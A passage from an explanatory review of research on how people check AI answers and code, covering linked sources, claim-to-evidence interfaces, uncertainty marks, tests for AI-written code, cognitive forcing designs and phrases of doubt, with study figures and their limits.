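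A check also has to be able to catch the error that matters. Accuracy was similar with the two tools on the first four pairs, but the last pair included a vehicle whose cargo space the AI often got wrong, because it confused the figures for seats up and seats down. On that pair, 93% of people chose correctly with the search engine and 47% with the AI. Redoing the AI's division would have confirmed the arithmetic without correcting the cargo figure. People could have found the mistake on a page of specifications, but only if they knew which measurement to look for.

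Of the 51 people using the AI, 30 asked a single question about the last pair. Of those 30, 23 received a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong vehicle. People rated the AI's results and the search engine's as equally reliable.

### Linked sources

Links make independent evidence quicker to find. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links with 308 people. Participants answered questions such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Before answering, they saw a response the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Half of the responses were wrong.

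| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Three links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones. People accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when they had no links, but links reversed this. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong.

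Links alone protected people best against wrong answers, but the best combination of features depends on how often the AI is right. If acceptance rates stayed the same, people would be most accurate with links alone when the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate AI, adding the explanation would help because people would accept more of its right answers. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people would be right 74% of the time with both features and 69% with links alone, but accepting every answer would make them right 90% of the time.

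Most of the protection seems to come from opening the links, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but ignored them and about 20% for those who had no links. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. They also spent about twice as long on the question.

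Even people who opened a source accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A page about South America's population may give the right figures but not the share who live in Brazil, so the reader still has to find two numbers and compare them.

Links can also make an answer seem better supported than it is. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to ChatGPT and rated how much they trusted each reply. The replies had zero, one or five citations. The researchers found these by searching the web for the finished answer, so the model had not used them as sources. For some participants, the researchers replaced the links with ones from other people's questions.

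Citations raised people's trust in answers even when the links were random, though relevant links raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. They trusted those answers less, either because checking lowered their trust or because they checked answers they already doubted.

### Tying each claim to its evidence

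A link to a 15-page paper leaves the reader to find the relevant passage. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits an AI's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the source papers. It also lists relevant claims that appear in the papers but not in the answer. This could be valuable because Park and colleagues found that people often miss omissions.

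Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers used PaperTrail to edit one AI-written draft about missions to Mars. They edited another with a simpler interface, in which clicking on a sentence showed the original passage from the paper. Both interfaces provided sources, so the experiment tested the effect of PaperTrail's extra detail.

People trusted the AI statistically significantly less with PaperTrail than with the simpler interface (an average of 3.68 versus 4.22 out of 7). But they kept about as much of the AI's draft with either interface. The similarity between the draft and the final text, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it. Their confidence in the finished work did not differ significantly either (4.05 and 4.27 out of 7).

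In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study of PaperTrail, people who doubted the AI more did not rewrite more of its work, but they may still have checked it better. The researchers measured reliance by counting changed words, which misses checks that find a claim correct and leave it as is. They did not report how many errors remained in the drafts, so we can't tell from the study whether PaperTrail improved them.

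Checking also took too much time and effort in this experiment. The researchers suggested spending about 20 minutes on each draft, and the AI took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. Participants rated PaperTrail as significantly less usable, and some found the screen cluttered. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Several wanted to read all four papers first, which would have led to better-informed edits but removed much of the reason for using an AI.

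PaperTrail's evidence is only partly independent of the AI. The passages come from the papers, but the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted the claims and decided which of them matched. When the researchers tested the extraction on biomedical abstracts, it recovered 88% of the claims that people had labelled. If PaperTrail shows no omitted claims, the answer may still be incomplete, because the model may have overlooked the same point twice.

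### Marking uncertain passages

Marking the figures most likely to be wrong can make checking them take less effort. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people an AI search tool built on GPT-3. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it generates. One version of the tool marked a measurement in red if its probability was 50% or less. A second version also marked the more probable measurements in green, and a third had no marks.

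When the AI tended to be wrong, 26% of people chose the right vehicle when there were no marks, 53% when there were only red marks, and 58% when there were red and green marks. The marks did not significantly change how people rated the tool's reliability or their experience of using it.

The marks worked by prompting people to ask again, mostly when the AI's first answer was likely to be wrong. Among people who began by asking the AI to compare the two vehicles directly, 2 of 19 asked a useful follow-up question when there were no marks. With marks, there were 15 useful follow-ups among 31 people when the first answer was usually wrong, and 5 among 24 when it was usually right.

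The conditions of the experiment were unusually favorable to the marks. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the last pair of vehicles. The false figures therefore tended to have low probabilities, and a second question usually produced the right ones. In ordinary use, a model can assign a high probability to a false figure, and asking again may produce the same mistake.

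A word's probability measures how strongly the model favoured that word, not whether the statement is true. Spatharioti and colleagues describe an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues that compared two ways of marking AI-written code. Marking the parts that programmers were likely to edit helped more than marking the parts the model had given a low probability. Designers could therefore test their marks by counting how many errors the marks cover and how often users miss an error because it is unmarked.

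### Warnings of inconsistency

Some wrong answers contradict themselves. One response in the experiment by Kim and colleagues said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader could have found the error in seconds without opening a link, because 213 million is about half of 430 million.

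Three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction like this. People accepted those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers had not planted the contradictions and only three questions had them, so part of the difference may have come from the questions themselves.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. Their experiment did not test such a warning, but one could help many people, because most accepted even the answers that contradicted themselves. A warning might also make people reject right answers that contain a minor inconsistency. The experiment could not measure this risk, because none of its right answers contained a contradiction.

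Software could also ask a model the same question several times and warn the user if the answers differ. Both methods compare the AI's statements only with each other, so they can reveal that at least one is false but cannot detect a mistake the AI makes consistently. If the AI had also given the wrong population for Brazil, its whole answer could have been false without contradicting itself.

### Tests for code

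Code is in some ways the easiest kind of AI output to check, because a program that took an hour to write may take a second to run. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. The output is evidence of what the code does, whatever the AI says about it. But somebody has to choose the input and know the correct output.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals in which programmers review AI-written tests or assertions instead of the whole program. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result and raises an error if it is false. Tests and assertions are usually shorter than the program, and they can clarify what the user wants as well as check the code. For example, if a test checks that a refund reduces a customer's bill, the user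 can confirm or correct that requirement before reading any of the code.

This saves effort only if people can tell when a test or assertion is wrong. Kaufman and colleagues gave 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and asked whether each assertion was correct. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

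One function took two lists and returned the items they had in common, without repeats. If the first list contained the number 1 twice and the second contained it once, the correct result was a single 1, but the incorrect assertion required two. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong. An assertion like this would reject correct code, and a programmer who trusted it might then break the code to satisfy it.

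Plain-language comments did not help overall. Programmers judged assertions less accurately when the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions than when it described the assertion exactly. They were also more confident with these incomplete comments than with no comment (4.25 versus 3.99 out of 5). A comment, like an explanation of a factual answer, can make people feel they understand something they have not checked.

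In a follow-up study, ten more programmers thought aloud as they judged assertions. Most used several methods, such as comparing each condition with the function's description or working through an example. They relied on intuition in 12 of 50 judgements and were wrong in 7 of those. When they suspected an error, they often looked for an input that would make the assertion fail. Software could find such inputs by running the assertion on many of them, and programmers would then judge one concrete example instead of an abstract rule.

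### When the checks pass and the code is wrong

Programmers can also test the code themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well 36 people did this when working with a coding agent. Each person completed six short Python tasks, such as adding up customers' charges or merging overlapping class times. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Before they could hand in a task, the code had to pass automatic checks whose contents they could not see. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

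The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. In the remaining two it had a visible defect, such as returning no result, which the checks caught and a comment explained.

People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks they failed. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded.

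Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three senses of oversight:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. The researchers measured it with ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what people did to check, such as rereading the requirements or running the code.
- **Effective oversight** is whether people found and fixed the defect.

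A person can feel careful and run several examples, and still hand in faulty code. The researchers traced how far people got with the 71 silent defects:

| What people did | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
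| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. Almost everyone did some extra checking, but in 23 tasks it was generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. In another five, they tested for a plausible risk that was not the defect. In five more, they misread evidence that was on the screen.

In the billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed this, because the total should have been zero. Cancellations were also part of the task, but testing a cancelled charge would not have revealed the defect. The refund test takes a few seconds to run, so most of the effort is in thinking of it. People caught the refund defect in 9 of 12 attempts. In the timetable task, the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes, and only 1 of 12 people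 fixed the error.

Passing the automatic checks seems to have reassured some people too much. One person said they "assumed the solution was correct" when both the automatic checks and their own test cases passed. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces should state what a passing check establishes and highlight the requirements it leaves untested, though the study did not try this. In the timetable task, a note such as "back-to-back classes not tested" would have given people the idea they were missing.

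Ratings of thoroughness were more informative than ratings of confidence. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost one point out of 5 higher for the defect they fixed. Thoroughness ratings were less useful for comparing people, because those who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others.

Counting activity would be a poor substitute, since people typed for a smaller share of the time when they fixed a defect than when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. They also spent longer on the task (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although some of that time must have gone into the repair. Participants wore smart glasses and a watch, but their eye movements, heart measurements and breathing measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed.

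### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Overall, people fixed silent defects about as often after a visible failure as before it. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A visible failure gives people a reason to doubt the agent, and that extra caution may have faded after a single success. But those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

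Feedback may have had a longer effect. Halfway through the session, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice may also have helped, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. Participants' confidence hardly changed after they saw their mistakes.

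The experiment compared kinds of defect rather than kinds of interface. Everyone could run the code, so the study cannot show how much that option helped. It does show that people may not use the tools they have, or may misread what the tools reveal. The tools worked in the 35 tasks where people produced evidence of the defect.

### What people need to know to check well

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are uncertain. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed, so people may learn to delegate work without learning to check it.

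Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experience or Python skill helped people judge assertions. Their result may differ from that of Dissanayake and colleagues because the tasks required different skills. Kaufman's participants judged a single line of code, where people at any level of experience might easily overlook an error. Dissanayake's participants also had to work out which requirement might have gone wrong and how to test it, then repair the code. Both studies relied on people's ratings of their own skill, and the link with skill in Dissanayake's study was only just statistically significant.

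Knowing the subject makes a check easier as well as more reliable. An accountant may see at a glance that a total is too large, while somebody else would have to add up the receipts. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Some respondents said they trusted AI less on important questions or on subjects they did not know. That is sensible, but people have the most trouble checking an answer when they do not know the subject. Most respondents who had noticed a false answer recognised it by the poor quality of its content, and they would have been less likely to notice one that was well written.

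A tool for non-experts therefore has to supply some of the missing knowledge. It could show a novice programmer an input and its output in everyday terms, such as "£20 charge, £20 refund, total £20". Someone who cannot read Python can still see that the total should be zero.

### Which evidence is independent of the AI

A check provides independent evidence if the AI's mistake could not also have produced the evidence. The tools differ in how far they meet this standard:

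| Tool | Where the evidence comes from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a source | The page, if the user opens it | Errors the page does not cover |
| Claims matched to passages | The passages, though the AI selects and matches them | Claims the AI overlooked or mismatched |
| Marked uncertain figures | The model's own probabilities | False figures the model strongly favoured |
| Warning of a contradiction | The AI's own statements | Errors the AI repeats consistently |
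| AI-written test | A real run, judged by the AI's idea of the right output | Misunderstandings shared by the code and the test |
| User's own test | A real run, judged by the user's idea of the right output | Cases the user did not think of |

Linked sources and users' own tests provide the most independent evidence but require the most effort. Marks and warnings come from the AI's own output, so they cannot confirm that an answer is right. They can still help if they lead people to open a source or run a test they would otherwise have skipped.

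An AI can also help plan a check without deciding its result. A coding agent could list the requirements that nobody has tested and suggest an input for each. The user would then write down the expected output before running the code. A user who has written that a charge and an equal refund should total zero is less likely to overlook a total of £20.

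## Making people think before they accept an answer

A checking tool doesn't help a user who accepts the answer without using the tool. Some interfaces therefore ask people for their own answer first, delay the AI's answer, or add words of doubt to make people think before they accept it. These designs help people reject some wrong answers but can also make them reject right ones, so overall accuracy does not always improve. There is very little evidence about what happens once people get used to these designs.

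### How forcing designs work

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick judgement so that the person has to reason about the decision. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors pause before they settle on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions for AI advice:

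- **Answer first:** the person decides alone, then sees the AI's suggestion and can change their answer.
- **Delay:** a message that the AI is processing the image appears for 30 seconds before the suggestion.
- **On request:** the suggestion appears only if the person clicks a button.

All three give people a chance to form their own view before they see the AI's. Someone who has already decided that the rice is the problem will notice if the AI names the chicken.

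Two of the three researchers had worked on the earlier experiment about fat in meals, and the new task was similar. People looked at a photograph of a meal, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and picked a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them with estimates of carbohydrate content and flavour similarity. It identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Each of the 199 crowdworkers used two designs. The full set also included a design with no AI and two ordinary displays that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately.

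| | No AI | Ordinary display | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Whole decision right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole decision right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing people to think first reduced over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. People with no AI still did far better on the same questions, and compared with them, forcing removed a little under half of the harm that the wrong advice caused. For the whole decision, including the replacement ingredient, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

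Forcing also failed to raise overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary displays and 67% with the forcing designs. That loss roughly cancelled out the gain on the questions the AI got wrong. The AI alone chose the right ingredient 75% of the time, more often than any group of people. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so designers cannot use this experiment to choose among them.

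### Liking a design and benefiting from it

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the differences were small. Trust averaged 3.72 out of 5 with the forcing designs and 3.91 with the ordinary displays, and willingness to use the system often averaged 3.62 and 3.78 respectively. Neither difference was significant, though people found the forcing designs more complex.

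People who trusted or liked the version they used tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation may reflect the people as much as the designs, because a trusting person may accept more wrong answers with any interface.

The researchers also measured participants' Need for Cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split them at the median. In the higher half, forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI's ingredient from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. Both halves became significantly better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, going from 8% to 29% in the higher half and from 9% to 26% in the lower. Only the higher half improved significantly on the whole decision. People who enjoy thinking seem to have gained more, but the gap is modest.

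Participants in the higher half for enjoyment of effortful thinking also liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary displays (3.44 against 3.75), while those in the lower half had no clear preference.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, and the rest answered both questions or neither. People rated the what-if question as more helpful, but they over-relied on the AI significantly less with the question about assumptions.

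Neither question significantly reduced over-reliance compared with having no question. The paper's results also conflict. In the raw figures, people judged the AI's work most accurately with the assumptions question, but in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants, they judged it least accurately with that question. The model also reverses the order of all the other groups and shows faulty plans as easier to judge than sound ones, while the raw figures show the opposite. This may be because the analysis counted right judgements as wrong. If so, people did judge the AI's work more accurately with the assumptions question than with no question, but the study cannot support that conclusion as it stands.

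In an experiment by Kewenig and colleagues, planning controls improved people's briefs but lowered their ratings of the AI's help. This is still the strongest evidence that ratings and benefits can diverge.

### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that over-reliance is often a choice rather than the failure to think that forcing designs are meant to correct. People weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from a right answer, and accept the AI's answer if checking isn't worth the effort. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as the task itself.

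The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also showed its path, which went through a wall when its answer was wrong.

| What the researchers changed | People compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes |
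| Path written as "left, up, right" instead of highlighted | 340, half of them from the first experiment | Over-reliance was higher with the written path |
| Path turned blue after it crossed a wall | 286, of whom 15 saw the blue path | Nobody who saw the blue path over-relied |
| Bonus of 50 cents for each right answer instead of 1 cent | 114 | Over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| How much money people thought an explanation was worth | 76 | People valued it more in harder mazes and when it was easier to read |

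The written path contained the same information as the highlighted one, but people over-relied on the AI about as much with it as with no explanation. They had to trace it through the maze one step at a time, which was almost as much work as solving the maze.

The bonus experiment helps explain why people in low-paid studies often accept wrong answers. If an AI is wrong one time in five, checking every maze earns an average of 0.2 cents more per maze at the lower bonus rate and 10 cents more at the higher one, so accepting the AI's answer without checking is sensible at the lower rate.

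If this argument is right, designers can make answers easier to check instead of forcing people to think about them. That should annoy people less, but mazes are an unusually favourable test. A path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, whereas most explanations only make an answer more plausible. The blue path is an even more special case, because software that detects when a path has crossed a wall could reject the wrong answer without involving the user.

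### Matching the explanation to the user's trust

Forcing everyone to think about every answer wastes the effort of people who are already careful. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried intervening only when a person's trust was very low or very high. When trust was low, the AI gave a supporting explanation, which argued for its answer. When trust was high, it gave a counter-explanation, which listed reasons the answer might be wrong.

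Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Answering first is a forcing design, so any benefit from the explanations was in addition to that design's effect.

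Doctors' trust in the AI predicted how often they wrongly accepted or rejected its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers tested both kinds of explanation in three settings: laypeople using an AI whose stated confidence matched its accuracy, doctors using the same kind of AI, and laypeople using an overconfident AI. The table shows the smallest and largest changes across the three settings, compared with people who got no explanations.

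| | Supporting explanation, trust of 4 or less | Counter-explanation, trust above 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | 13% to 31% lower | |
| Over-reliance | | 10% to 23% lower |
| Both kinds of error added together | 9% to 38% lower | 19% to 36% lower |
| Accuracy | 10% to 19% higher | 8% to 20% higher |

The paper's summary reports that inappropriate reliance fell by up to 38% and accuracy improved by up to 20%. These are the largest gains in the table, and they come from different explanations. They cover only cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI and had very low or very high trust in it. Across all disagreements, the benefit of counter-explanations was smaller.

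Explanations worked less well when they appeared every time. Constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. With the overconfident AI, laypeople with high trust did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they saw none. The researchers suspect that people stop reading counter-explanations closely when they appear every time.

Pauses had mixed results in a test that included only laypeople. When trust was high, making people wait 10 seconds after they saw the AI's answer reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, a 10-second message saying the AI was thinking did not help. The message was also untrue, because the AI did no extra work during the wait.

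Most of these experiments used a simulated AI, but a test with Llama 3.1 8B and 30 laypeople in each group gave similar results. When trust was very low or very high, accuracy after a disagreement was 68% with the matched explanations and 58% without them.

This design would be hard to copy in a product because it depends on knowing how much the user trusts the AI. The participants reported their trust after every question, which few customers would tolerate. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's recent experience with the AI, such as how often it had been right, but none of their methods could reliably identify moments of low or high trust. Participants also learned the right answer each time, which users of a product often never do.

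High trust in an AI is sometimes justified. If the AI is much more accurate than its user, a counter-explanation may lead the user to reject a correct answer.

### Phrases such as "I'm not sure"

A simpler way to prompt thought is to express doubt in the answer itself. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Most participants also saw answers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of these answers were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but").

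| | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | |
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it significantly less and their accuracy rose by about nine percentage points. Impersonal expressions of doubt had smaller, statistically nonsignificant effects. Even with first-person doubt, people did no better than those who had no AI, which is unsurprising because the AI was right only half the time.

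The phrases appeared at random, so they were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones. They seem to have helped by making people more careful in general. In the first-person group, accuracy was almost the same on answers with the phrase (76%) and without it (74%). The red marks on vehicle measurements worked differently, because they appeared mostly on figures likely to be wrong.

Here too, the more useful design was less popular. People were significantly less willing to use the AI that expressed doubt in the first person than either of the other two versions.

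Users responded more favourably to similar phrases in *Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, 2026), which found positive effects on user experience in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. People who verified answers by reading the agent's explanation reported less trust and reliance than those who checked its sources, but found the process more seamless. Lower reliance helps only when the answer is wrong, so these results are better evidence about experience than about accuracy. The paper also emphasises that users need some expertise to verify answers efficiently.

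### Time, annoyance and rejected good answers

Forcing takes time by design. A 30-second delay on each of 100 questions adds 50 minutes, and in the experiment with meals, the forcing designs as a group produced no clear gain in overall accuracy. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested six other forms of friction with 24 people writing with a chatbot. The friction increased their workload and slowed them down, but it also made them feel that the writing was more their own. A student or novelist might accept that trade-off, while someone writing a routine email probably would not.

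Words of doubt add less time. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people spent about 23 seconds longer on answers with the impersonal phrase than on answers without it. The first-person phrase added about 11 seconds, which was not significant. The larger risk with such phrases is that people rely too little on correct answers. In the first-person group, adding the phrase to a wrong answer raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, while adding it to a right answer lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. At those rates, adding the phrase at random would reduce people's overall accuracy if the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For the impersonal phrase, the threshold is about 57%. These thresholds are rough, but they suggest that an accurate AI should express doubt only where it is more likely to be wrong.

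People may also get used to forcing designs and stop thinking when these designs appear. Users of coding agents become less likely to refuse a dangerous command after dozens of approval prompts. *Position*, a 2026 paper on uncertainty as a signal to users, argues that researchers should study AI advice as a repeated exchange, in which people gradually settle on when to accept an answer and when to verify it. A user who often reads "I'm not sure" above a right answer may reasonably learn to ignore the warning.

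Nobody knows yet how quickly this happens. The experiments with meals, mazes and medical questions each lasted a single session. The field study by Asisof and colleagues took the research outside the laboratory, but no known study from 2025 or 2026 measured whether forcing still works after weeks or months of use. Medical research on checklists may provide some answers.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This would reduce the delay and annoyance, and might slow habituation, but it would require a reasonable estimate of when the AI is likely to be wrong and the user is likely to know better.

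Asking users for their own answer first suits decisions they could make alone, such as whether to approve a loan. It makes little sense for a 20-page report, because users would have to write the report themselves. A designer could instead ask for one expectation that takes seconds to state, such as a rough total, and show it beside the AI's figure.
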